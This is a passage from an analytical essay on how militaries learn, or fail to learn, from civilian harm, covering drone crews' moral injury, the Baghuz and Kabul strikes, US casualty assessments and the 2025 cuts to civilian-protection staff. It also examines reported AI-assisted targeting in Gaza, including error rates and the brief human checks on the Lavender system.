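Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these experiences in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*. They surveyed about 370 active-duty drone personnel on how often they had seen 16 kinds of combat event, how much support they had from peers and leaders, and whether they had experienced moral injury. Events involving non-combatants and events that made people feel responsible were especially strongly linked to moral injury. Overall, what people had seen mattered about twice as much as social support. Support from leaders was most relevant to feelings of betrayal.

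If these results hold, harm to civilians registers with the people watching it, which is the first requirement for moral feedback. But some of the association may come from the questions in the moral injury questionnaire, which Litz's review criticizes. A person who has watched civilians die is likely to agree that he has witnessed something morally wrong, even if it no longer troubles him. The researchers also suggest that people with the most injurious experiences may have been more likely to leave, in which case the survey would have missed them.

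### Where the distress went

The US Air Force responded to its 2010 survey by placing psychologists with top-secret clearances in drone units, and some commanders made workloads and shift rotations more predictable. Creech Air Force Base in Nevada now has a Human Performance Team of chaplains, psychologists and other specialists. Sixta Rinehart describes a presentation there on the psychology of killing that also covers just war theory and why strikes occur. It is optional, but units often ask for it.

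These measures were sensible and may well have helped people, but they were aimed at the crew's health. Neither Chappelle and colleagues nor Sixta Rinehart describes any way for a clinician or chaplain to pass a crew's doubts about a strike to the people who review strikes. Some crew members fear they could lose their security clearance even for discussing their missions with support staff. Sixta Rinehart proposes briefing the support staff on the missions. That would make the conversations easier, but crews can speak frankly to chaplains partly because chaplains keep what they hear confidential, so the doubts might still not reach the reviewers.

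The name for a problem can affect what an institution does about it. According to Sixta Rinehart, the US Marines say "inner conflict" instead of "moral injury" to avoid suggesting that a Marine acted unlawfully. The term protects Marines who did nothing illegal from suspicion, but it also makes the problem sound as if it comes from within the Marine, when the cause may have been a bad order.

Colon Rivera and colleagues likewise recommend debriefings, training for leaders and better preparation for crews. Events involving non-combatants had some of the strongest links to moral injury, so killing fewer civilians would presumably also help. They don't recommend this, which is understandable because they are mostly Air Force psychologists and do not choose the targets. But if an institution sends reports of distress only to psychologists, the people who choose the targets may never see them.

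President Trump signed the US defence authorization act for 2026 on 18 December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires the Pentagon to conduct a broader study of drone crews, assessing PTSD, depression, burnout, moral injury and other conditions. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) reports that the study must cover people who analyse combat imagery or assess targets as well as those who fly the aircraft. The anthropologist Georgia Butcher told the site that analysts were "long overdue" for inclusion. She would add communications staff, who watch the same video without taking part in the decision.

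The Pentagon must also compare drone personnel with crews of conventional combat aircraft and with troops in non-flying roles. According to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026), it must examine stresses including night shifts, isolation and exposure to civilian casualties, and judge whether existing mental health services are adequate. In the original proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*, Horsford (2025) asked for recommendations on screening, treatment and prevention, but did not ask whether crews had raised concerns about particular strikes or what their commanders had done about them.

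The report is due on 18 December 2026, one year after the signing. There was no sign of a public version by early December, although the Pentagon may already have sent its findings to Congress.

Lee reports that RAF squadrons routinely showed videos of strikes at morning briefings so that crews could learn from one another's mistakes and successes. Some operators found this stressful, and a former crew member said, "You can't hide things". These briefings can improve a crew's aim or timing, but they seem less likely to encourage a junior operator to tell the whole squadron that he doubts a strike should have happened.

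The video also lets many people beyond the small crew witness a remote strike. They may include people in the squadron's operations room, at a command centre in Qatar and in intelligence agencies. By the earlier toy calculation, having more witnesses should make it much more likely that somebody reports a wrongful strike. But these viewers share a chain of command, and each can easily feel less responsible when so many others are watching.

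### Crew members and analysts who went public

Brandon Bryant, a US Air Force sensor operator from 2007 to 2011, was one of the first drone operators to speak openly about the work. In his first strike, he watched on an infrared screen as a wounded man bled and his cooling body became the same colour as the ground. On a later mission, his crew followed five men carrying explosives through Afghanistan, waited until they were asleep and killed them. Bryant called this "cowardly murder". When an interviewer asked whether he had PTSD, he said his problem was more a moral injury.

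Bryant also told *GQ* in 2013 that a small figure had run round the corner of a house in Afghanistan just before his missile hit the house. He thought it was a child. The crew asked about it at the time over a chat system, and an intelligence observer replied that it was a dog. The story rests on Bryant's word. If it is accurate, he saw what he needed to see on camera and asked the right question, but someone he had never met dismissed it in a short message.

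Cian Westmoreland felt responsible for people's deaths without having watched them die. He was an Air Force technician who helped to build a communications relay station at Kandahar in 2009, and a later performance report credited him with assisting in more than 200 enemy kills. The number made him feel guilty about his part, and he doubted that all of the dead were enemies. In November 2015 he, Bryant and two other veterans wrote an open letter to President Obama, arguing that drone strikes on civilians fuelled hatred and helped terrorist groups to recruit.

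Daniel Hale worked in Afghanistan as an Air Force intelligence analyst and later took a job with a defence contractor. He gave a reporter secret documents that the news site The Intercept published in October 2015 as *The Drone Papers*. According to one document, nearly 90% of the people killed in airstrikes during five months of an operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. Hale pleaded guilty under the Espionage Act, and in July 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. He told the court that he had acted out of guilt over the killings. Prosecutors argued that he had endangered national security.

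It's difficult to say whether any of them changed policy. In July 2016 President Obama ordered the government to publish yearly figures on deaths from strikes outside war zones, but human rights groups and journalists had been demanding this for years. President Trump revoked the requirement in 2019. Hale's disclosures gave the public information about the strikes that a crew member's personal story could not have. His sentence gave other analysts a strong reason not to do the same.

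### Whether distance numbs

Drone operators have gasped with relief when a missile landed or decided that they could no longer fire one. Some early critics of drones were therefore wrong to think that operators in general would see only blips on a screen and kill as if they were playing a video game.

It may still be true of some operators, or become true of them with time. Some of Ross's colleagues had heart rates that no longer rose much as a strike approached, and people who could not bear the work may have quit. None of these studies tested whether drone crews fire more readily than soldiers or pilots of crewed aircraft, which is what the critics feared most. A crew's distress is poor evidence of restraint, since the policemen at Józefów were often horrified by what they were doing and carried on.

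There is better evidence that seeing the victims matters more than physical distance, though nobody has tested this directly on people who kill. A good test would compare Reaper crews with the crews of aircraft that launch Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres. The Storm Shadow crews are much closer to their targets than Reaper crews in Nevada, but they don't watch the people they kill. Lee's interviews make it hard to believe that Reaper crews find killing easier, as they should if physical distance were what mattered. In the ladybug experiment, it made no significant difference whether the machine was in the next room or another state.

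An air force may not use what its drone crews see. To treat distress as a warning, it would need to know which strike caused it, but in its surveys operators report kinds of event without identifying particular strikes. The surveys are also anonymous, because operators might otherwise hide their symptoms, so nobody can ask a troubled operator afterward what he saw.

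## United States strikes that killed civilians and the reforms that followed, 2019–2025

US personnel sometimes saw within minutes that an airstrike had killed civilians. In the two best-known cases, the military still took weeks or years to admit the deaths, and it promised large changes only after journalists reported them. Officers chose these targets mainly from video and intelligence reports, before AI was central to targeting.

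### Baghuz, March 2019

By March 2019 the last fighters of the Islamic State (ISIS) in Syria had retreated with their families to a strip of land by the river at Baghuz. On 18 March they counter-attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces, a US-backed militia, which asked for air support. Dave Philipps and Eric Schmitt reconstructed what followed in *How the U.S. Hid an Airstrike That Killed Dozens of Civilians in Syria* (2021), a *New York Times* investigation. Staff at an air operations centre in Qatar were watching a crowd of women and children on high-definition drone video when an American jet bombed it. An analyst asked in the chat who had dropped the bomb. "We just dropped on 50 women and children," another replied. The special operations task force that had called in the strike was relying on a drone with a poorer camera.

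Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an air force lawyer at the centre, thought the strike might be a war crime. He told the crews to keep their video, then reported the strike to his superiors and to the air force's criminal investigators. One investigator replied that they would probably not look into it, because they usually investigated civilian deaths only when heavy press coverage was likely. Korsak then went to the Pentagon's inspector general. Gene Tate, an evaluator there, pressed for action and says he lost his job over it. In 2021 Korsak wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

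These witnesses saw the harm and objected to it despite their distance, and the objection reached several offices that could have acted. The military opened an internal review but publicly acknowledged the strike only after the *Times* sent it the reporters' findings, according to Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike*.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a new review under General Michael Garrett, whose committee examined 124 documents and 29 hours of video. The summary, U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022), largely clears the commander who authorized the strike. Garrett found that the commander had received repeated assurances that no civilians were in the area, had relied on data that was "not fully accurate" through no fault of his own, and had not broken the law of war. But units had been late in submitting both the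 first assessment and the investigation that followed. The case was still open in May 2022 because nobody had taken the administrative steps to close it, which would have put it in the Pentagon's reports to Congress.

Garrett found no evidence that anyone had meant to conceal the strike, and he judged a complaint to the inspector general's hotline unsubstantiated. Common Dreams (2022) quotes someone involved who disputed that the reports had merely been late: "We believe there was no reporting." Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the Pentagon released only a two-page summary, which Shiel criticizes in *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation*. Whether the failure was neglect or concealment matters much more for blame than for learning, because an army learns as little from a case it forgot to close as from one that someone hid.

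### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, a strike cell (a remote operations centre that directs airstrikes) was looking for the next attacker. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* describes how the cell, based in Qatar, picked out Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and followed his car around the city. Intelligence had warned of a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, and Ahmadi was driving one.

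The team watched Ahmadi for eight hours and mistook his ordinary errands for preparation for an attack. When he parked at home, a drone fired a missile at the car. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. The youngest was two, according to the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict.

The next day Major General Hank Taylor told reporters that the strike had hit "an imminent ISIS-K threat", referring to the Afghan branch of ISIS, and that there had been significant secondary explosions (Rev's *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30* (2021)). General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, called it "a righteous strike". *Times* reporters then went to the house, interviewed relatives and colleagues, and collected security-camera footage of Ahmadi's day. They found that he had been loading containers of water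 for his family, and saw no sign of a second explosion. A week after they published their findings, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, called the strike a "tragic mistake".

During those weeks, the Pentagon accepted that civilians might have died but insisted that the mission had succeeded (Michigan Public, 2021). Military documents that the *Times* later obtained show that analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and concluded within three hours that at least three children were dead. The military therefore recognized part of the harm quickly, but it was reporters who showed that there had been no attacker in the car.

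Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike from outside the chain of command that carried it out. His team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. The video contained evidence of a child two minutes before the launch. Said sympathized with the people who had missed it with only hours to work. "I had the luxury of time to review that data over weeks," he told reporters, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

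Said found no crime and recommended no discipline, though he left decisions about discipline to commanders. In December Austin accepted their advice to punish nobody. Said also proposed that strike cells include people whose job is to challenge the team's assumptions. This was a sensible response, because the team had watched the victim clearly for eight hours, which only gave them more behaviour to misread, and nobody had stopped the strike.

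### The casualty files and the RAND review

Baghuz and Kabul might have been unusual, so the better evidence comes from records of many strikes. In March 2017 the journalist Azmat Khan began requesting the military's assessments of alleged civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. After lawsuits, the *Times* obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments, covering September 2014 to January 2018. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, reported these results:

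| What the assessments contained | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Claims the military accepted as "credible" | 216 of 1,311 (16%) |
| Assessments that included a visit to the site | 1 |
| Assessments that included interviews with witnesses or survivors | 2 |
| Accepted cases with a recommendation for a full investigation | Fewer than 12% |
| Cases with any further review, recommendation or recorded lesson | About a quarter |
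| Findings of wrongdoing or disciplinary action | None |

A low acceptance rate doesn't prove bad faith, because some claims lacked a usable place or date and other forces were bombing the same cities. But officers also rejected claims for poor reasons. One officer received a report of a strike on a funeral in Mosul and searched for strikes near the closest cemetery, though the mourners had gathered at a family's house. Others abandoned a claim of about 30 deaths in the Siha district because they could not find the district on their maps. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the *Times* found it on Google Maps as "Sihah".

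Congress had separately ordered an independent review, which two research organizations, the RAND Corporation and CNA, completed in 2021. For the review, published as *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) interviewed more than 80 people and analysed a sample of military assessments. They found officers who were sincerely committed to protecting civilians and policies that often went beyond what the law of war requires. But they also found that the military was poorly equipped to discover when it had failed to protect civilians.

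Aerial video cannot show people under a collapsed roof. McNerney and colleagues cite an earlier study of Afghanistan in which video reviews had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them. The official standard was that a claim was credible if it was more likely than not to be true, but assessors often rejected claims about buildings unless military imagery positively showed dead or injured civilians. If a camera had missed a family before a strike, assessors could therefore rely on its footage afterwards to conclude that no family had been there.

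In March 2017 American forces bombed a school near Raqqa that they believed held 30 ISIS fighters. Assessors rejected reports of civilian deaths because no military image confirmed them. Investigators from Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission later interviewed local people, including victims' relatives, and learned that civilians had been living there. The military then changed its finding.

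The armed forces learned little even from the cases they accepted. McNerney and colleagues were told that people involved in a strike often never saw the results of its investigation. Files were kept on separate systems, and one official had to fly to another country to retrieve a hard copy of a database of strike video. "We called it a hot mess," McNerney told Army Times (2022). In 2018 Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, tried to analyse the assessments together for a Joint Chiefs of Staff study, and he told Khan that almost all of his findings were cut. Lewis also co-wrote the RAND review, so the two accounts are not fully independent. They draw on different interviews but overlapping sets of official records.

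Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, said that investigators may be unable to reach a site in hostile territory. That was a fair answer while ISIS held a city, but it is less convincing for the years afterwards, when Khan and her colleagues visited nearly 100 of the sites in Iraq and Syria. They did not choose those sites at random, so their finding that the military often undercounted the dead may not apply equally elsewhere.

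### Who found the mistakes

The Joint Chiefs' 2018 study most clearly separates the civilian harm that the military detected from the harm that outsiders reported. Military sources helped identify 168 of 191 accepted incidents in the war against ISIS. Yet outside reports accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. McNerney and colleagues explain that the military was good at noticing harm to a few people in the open or in vehicles but much worse at finding people inside buildings, where a single strike can kill many more.

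At Tokhar, in Syria, American forces bombed what they believed were three staging areas and reported killing 85 fighters. They later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might also have died. Khan's team interviewed survivors in 2018 and concluded that the buildings were houses where villagers were sheltering and that more than 120 villagers had died. Even a conscientious drone crew could not have reported those deaths from its video alone.

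Insiders sometimes saw what had gone wrong. During a series of strikes in Mosul on 13 January 2017, a participant typed "looks like children as well" into the chat. A later review found that the video clearly showed eight unarmed people, some apparently children, moving in the rubble between the first and second bombs. The military accepted that eight civilians had died and ordered no further investigation. An analyst who captured strike imagery told Khan that superiors would "tell the cameras to look somewhere else" when they knew they had hit a bad target. If this was common, some of the gaps in strike footage were deliberate, but Khan's only evidence for it is one anonymous witness.

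Outsiders were better at forcing a response, partly because officers could not order them to drop the matter. But they still needed help from insiders. The Baghuz story depended on people who had seen the chat log or worked on the case, and the casualty files were the military's own records. The Kabul reporters needed less help because they could reach the house and the aid agency's cameras. Outsiders also paid more attention to some strikes than others. The military admitted to the civilian deaths in Kabul, a capital full of journalists, in under three weeks, but took until September 2020 to acknowledge 16 deaths in a January 2017 strike on Mosul. It had first dismissed the Mosul claim based on 82 seconds of video.

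### The "honest mistakes" defence

Urban told Khan that an honest mistake, made on the best available information, was not in itself a reason for discipline. Talbert and Wolfendale argue in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* that few if any of these killings were honest mistakes. They accept that a crew may sincerely believe its target is an enemy, but they argue that ignorance excuses people only if it doesn't come from caring too little about those they might harm. For example, a driver who never looks in the mirror isn't excused by not having seen the cyclist.

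The philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale apply this to organizations as well as individuals. An army can suppress knowledge by covering up past killings or investigating them poorly. It can divide knowledge so that the person who fires does not know why someone else chose the target. It can also fail to answer questions that it knows how to answer. Each person may then act on a reasonable belief that nobody would hold if they knew everything the organization knew or could have found out. Talbert and Wolfendale borrow the political scientist Neta Crawford's term "systemic collateral damage" for accidents that recur predictably because of how an institution works. Crawford points out that civilian deaths rose and fell as American rules changed, so some must have been avoidable.

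One proposed standard of care is that American planners show foreign civilians at least as much concern as they would expect an enemy to show Americans. The United States would probably not accept an apology from a foreign air force that kept no usable record of which Americans it had killed by mistake.

This argument is convincing about the institution. The casualty files contain the same errors year after year, and McNerney and colleagues found that a 2010 study had already warned about the state of the data. Garrett's conclusion about Baghuz also fits the argument well, because if the commander acted reasonably on inaccurate data, the fault may lie with whoever supplied it, and clearing him doesn't settle that question.

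It is less convincing about the people who carry out the strikes. Talbert and Wolfendale suggest that targeting policies and algorithms may have selected Ahmadi, but Said described people misreading video under the threat of another bombing. Confirmation bias also affects people who care a great deal. The files contain evidence of such care. Before one strike in Mosul, operators twice called off a weapon release because civilians had come into view. They fired on the next attempt and killed a man pushing a cart.

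Punishing every error also has a practical drawback. McNerney and colleagues found that investigations carry a stigma of wrongdoing, which gives people a reason to avoid them. An analyst may keep a doubt to himself if he expects a colleague to lose his career over it. But forgiving honest mistakes helps an army learn only if it then studies them. Most of these files recorded no lesson, so the military was sparing people blame without doing the work that would justify it.

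### The 2022 plan and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence

On 27 January 2022 Austin ordered the Pentagon to prepare a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. InterAction's *Civil Society Guidance for the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) attributes the order to press reports and demands from civil society. Much of the plan's content was older. It incorporated 61 of 68 recommendations from nine earlier studies, according to *Civilian Harm* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command during Trump's first term, traced the new offices to work begun then. People inside the government had therefore known for some time what to fix, and the publicity seems to have persuaded their superiors to act.

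The plan contained more than a hundred actions for fiscal years 2022 to 2025. It called for fuller information about civilian life in war zones, including the infrastructure people depend on, measures against confirmation bias and mistaken identity, and standard ways to record and learn from harm. Congress wrote the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law in 2022, and the center opened the next year to provide training, expertise and tools. ProPublica describes the wider method as placing specialists in civilian harm within targeting teams, where they could raise doubts before anyone fired.

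With these reforms, the Pentagon changed its methods but did not ask whether it should fight wars from the air in crowded cities, so this was mostly single-loop learning. It was still a serious attempt to fix the points where information had been getting lost. By January 2025 the Center had 40 staff and had given basic training to 212 people from military commands, intelligence agencies and other departments. It expected to be fully operational by the end of that year.

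### The cuts from 2025

In March 2025, officials told staff at the Center and at the Pentagon's policy office for civilian harm that both would close (Ismay and Khan, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*). Nearly 170 people across the armed forces faced dismissal or reassignment. Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, had asked senior commanders whether to eliminate the programme, reduce it to a small office in Washington, or cut 65% of the staff and keep it working. According to Defense One (2026), every commander rejected elimination, and nine chose the 65% cut. They would have had to work under the programme's restrictions, so their support is good evidence that it was useful.

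The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) cites the Center's own annual report, which shows that its staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten to one, though the command refilled a handful of posts for the 2026 war with Iran. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the legal requirement that the Center exist. The Center stayed open, but Wes Bryant, its former chief of harm assessments, says it had little influence on operations. Bryant lost his post after objecting publicly to the cuts and is not a neutral source, but the staffing figures are official.

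The Pentagon gave few reasons. *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) reported that an Army official described the reorganization as streamlining, and the Center's annual report mentioned a "realignment of priorities and resources". Stars and Stripes (2026) reported the inspector general's finding that the plan had been making progress until 2025 and that funding then ended without any announced decision by Hegseth. A better argument for the cuts would have been that the rules suited small wars against insurgents. McNerney and colleagues had met planners preparing for war with China or Russia who doubted that lessons from those smaller wars would apply. McNerney's team replied that a war with China or Russia would probably reach large cities, where civilians would be in more danger and the military would have more trouble knowing whom it had killed.

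The Pentagon also stopped work on a central database of civilian harm, which was meant to replace the scattered files McNerney had complained about. Meanwhile, the Center developed an AI assistant to help staff analyse where civilians were during operations. In an Army exercise, it cut the time needed for such an assessment by 97%. That could protect people if it gives commanders information they would not have had time to gather otherwise. But without reliable records of whom the strikes killed, the Army will struggle to find out how often the assistant is wrong.

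## Israel's AI-generated target lists in Gaza

The Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people in Israel. In the war that followed, Israeli intelligence officers used software to help find people and buildings in Gaza to bomb. Much of the public evidence about how they did so comes from six of these officers, who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. His investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), appeared in +972 Magazine and Local Call, sister news sites critical of the war. If the officers are right, the army measured how often the software was wrong before relying on it, then stopped collecting the information needed to show which strikes were mistakes. The Israeli military denies most of their account.

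### From surveillance data to an approved strike

In Israel's earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a commander, find out where he lived and establish when he was there. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, far too many to handle in the old way. The officers described a faster process:

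1. A program called Lavender compared surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with data on known militants. It gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
2. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak the list held 37,000 people.
3. An officer checked that the target was a man.
4. Tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, alerted an officer when the man entered his family's home.
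5. Another program estimated how many civilians were in the house, and officers compared its figure with the number they were allowed to kill.
6. The air force bombed the house, usually at night. For a junior target it used an unguided bomb, which could bring down the whole building.

A 2021 book, which Abraham attributes to the commander of the intelligence unit 8200, gives examples of clues such a program might use. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, all of which many civilians would do in wartime.

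The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets instead of people. According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts built up a bank of targets before any war began, so that the military would not run short. The military likewise describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests buildings for an analyst to investigate. The dispute is mainly about Lavender and about how much anyone investigated the suggestions.

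### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published a description of both tools in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. In it, the IDF calls reports that the tools select targets autonomously "completely false". The IDF had already responded to the *Guardian* in a statement that the AI Incident Database reprinted as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

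| Question | The officers | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A program that scores people by how likely they are to be militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence and makes no such prediction |
| What was the list? | Up to 37,000 potential targets | Not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Who checked the names? | An officer, for about 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was male | An analyst, who must verify each target independently, and an officer who must approve it |
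| How many civilians could a strike kill? | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks, and over 100 for some senior commanders | No fixed number, because commanders assess each strike individually |
| Why bomb homes? | Homes were the easiest places to find people | Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians |
| Which bombs? | Unguided ones for junior targets | Mostly precision-guided ones overall, with aircraft systems to aim the rest |

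The officers partly agreed with the military about Hamas's tactics, but said the army routinely bombed suspects in houses where there was no military activity.

Most of the military's replies describe what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if commanders relaxed the rules under pressure or nobody enforced them. The military's denial that Lavender makes predictions is harder to accept. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that ranked people by how similar they were to known militants. He said the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. He did not name the system, and he stressed that people made the final decisions.

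Other evidence supports parts of the officers' account. Intelligence veterans interviewed for the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* confirmed that the army had used all three tools widely. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully check the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

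The main new source from 2026 is a documentary based on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Its directors describe it in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), whose title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Some of the testimony had already appeared in Abraham's articles, so not all 24 witnesses are new. The military disputed the film's allegations when the film went online for free in December, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026). Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. His objection is reasonable where a junior officer infers what the cabinet intended, but it is weaker against officers who describe checks they made themselves.

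The death toll is no longer much disputed. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted about 70,000 in January, according to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. These totals can't show how many people died because Lavender had marked someone in their house.

### What the error rate implies

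About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then approved the list for general use. At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants. The officers did not say how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked, so this figure is an estimate of the people put in danger, not of those killed.

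If staff checked 300 names, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 6.6% to 13.4% because of sampling error alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

Changes to the threshold could matter more. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that commanders shouted at his team for more targets and that on slow days they attacked people with lower scores. Civilians outnumber militants in Gaza so heavily that wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them puts thousands on the list. The 3,700 errors amount to only about one civilian in 600. If a lower threshold had raised that to one in 300, the list would have held about 7,500 civilians. None of the officers mentioned a new sample check after the threshold changed.

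The original check may also have used too loose a definition of a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender was troubled that its training data included civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. Reviewers who shared the team's definition would have counted a rescue worker as a correct result, even if they had checked every name on the list.

### What an officer could catch in 20 seconds

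B. said the only check he had to make was to listen for a woman's voice. Hamas's military wing has no women, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender had probably made an error. This check could catch cases where a militant had given his phone to his wife. But B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a phone had passed to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check could not catch those. If one in ten names was wrong, an officer who approved 50 a day could approve up to five wrong men daily without ever learning it. Participants in the overtrust experiments also never learned of their errors.

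One officer defended the quick checks by saying that nobody has time in a war to investigate every junior militant. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 200 analysts working eight-hour shifts would need about 23 days. Those analysts would have had other urgent work, and an hour per name might not have been enough. But Unit 8200 alone has several thousand personnel, so the army could probably have made the longer checks if it had been willing to bomb more slowly.

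### What the army recorded after a strike

In earlier wars, intelligence staff did a battle damage assessment after an assassination, which included listening to bereaved relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. The officers said the army dropped this for junior targets to save time. The air force reported whether it had destroyed the building, and the officers moved on to the next name. One said, "You don't know exactly how many you killed, and who you killed."

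This made it almost impossible for a wrongly marked man's death to lead to a correction. Somebody would have had to discover that he was not a militant, record the error, and use the record to change the scores of people like him. None of the officers described anyone doing this. The IDF says it regularly updates the database and verifies its contents, but does not say whether the results of strikes play any part. B. said the system "has proven itself", but without the results of strikes, the main evidence for his claim was a sample taken two weeks into the war.

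The estimates of civilian deaths had the same weakness. According to the officers, the program took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house for ten counted as five people. But families were sheltering together, so the house might hold nobody or several families. For a time the permitted number of civilian deaths was five, so this house would have qualified for a strike even with all ten people at home. The army did not watch the houses beforehand to check the estimates, and without an assessment afterwards it could not learn how wrong they had been.

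The Israeli military told the *Guardian* that commanders judge whether expected civilian deaths are proportionate using the information they have before a strike, "not on the basis of its results in hindsight". This is a sensible way to decide whether a commander is guilty, but the military has to look at the results to find out whether the information was reliable.

In the same statement, the army promises thorough investigations of "exceptional incidents". But if the army accepts in advance that one name in ten will be wrong, a strike on the wrong man is not exceptional. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one officer said. The statement includes no example or outcome of an investigation into the death of someone Lavender wrongly marked.

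Some officers learned about mistakes anyway. One understood that his target was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force did not bomb the house until 3 a.m. By then the man had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. The officer said this made him want to speak to Abraham, so his distress did lead him to report what had happened, though to a journalist.

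### Officers who had doubts

B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. "The machine did it coldly," he told Abraham. "And that made it easier." A grieving soldier may well choose worse targets, which is a serious argument for using software. But several officers described an atmosphere of revenge in the army, and people in that atmosphere set the threshold and decided how many civilians each strike could kill. The software could not remove their anger from those decisions, and it made the decisions easier for officers like B. to carry out.

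He still had some misgivings. One attack on a battalion commander, which he and his colleagues knew would kill more than 100 civilians, seemed to him to cross "some red line". He also came to believe that killing so many Palestinians would make Israelis less safe, which was one reason he gave the interview. Another officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. This made sense to him at the time and seemed like a serious decision only in retrospect.

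Other officers could hear the people they were about to kill. One told Abraham and Szor that he had cleared hundreds of strikes knowing that a family was going about its normal life, with a man talking to his wife, a television on or a baby crying. Asked why, he said he understood that the objective was to destroy. Neither distance nor ignorance explains his decision. The directors say that some witnesses came forward out of guilt or shame and others out of professional pride, but they chose not to dwell on motives, so the film can't show which was more common.

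A reservist whom the London Review of Books calls David volunteered for an intelligence unit a few days after 7 October. The unit had only monitored people before the war, but when the war began the army assigned it to find targets. People it had been watching became possible targets, though many of them were not involved in Hamas's military operations. David said some colleagues were shocked by the number of civilian deaths but compartmentalized their feelings, and others did not care.

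In 2024 David and 41 other reservists signed an open letter saying they would no longer serve in the war. He told his interviewer that the mass bombings were "depraved", but the letter did not mention the civilians killed in Gaza and argued instead for a deal to free the Israeli hostages. That may have been the argument most likely to persuade other Israelis, but a commander who read the letter would have learned nothing about bad targets. The signers were also very few compared with the 360,000 reservists the army had mobilized.

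In an earlier and much more direct letter, 43 veterans of Unit 8200 wrote in September 2014 that their work exposed innocent Palestinians to surveillance, extortion and death. The reservists among them refused to take part in actions against Palestinians. Over the following decade, the military automated much more of that work, and London Review of Books reports that commanders gave medals to conscripts who helped automate it. Michael Milshtein, a former head of military intelligence's Palestinian department, and the former general Itzhak Brik warned that the new tools were eroding traditional intelligence skills. The army paid little attention to either this practical objection or the veterans' moral one.

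### Whether rules or software did more of the killing

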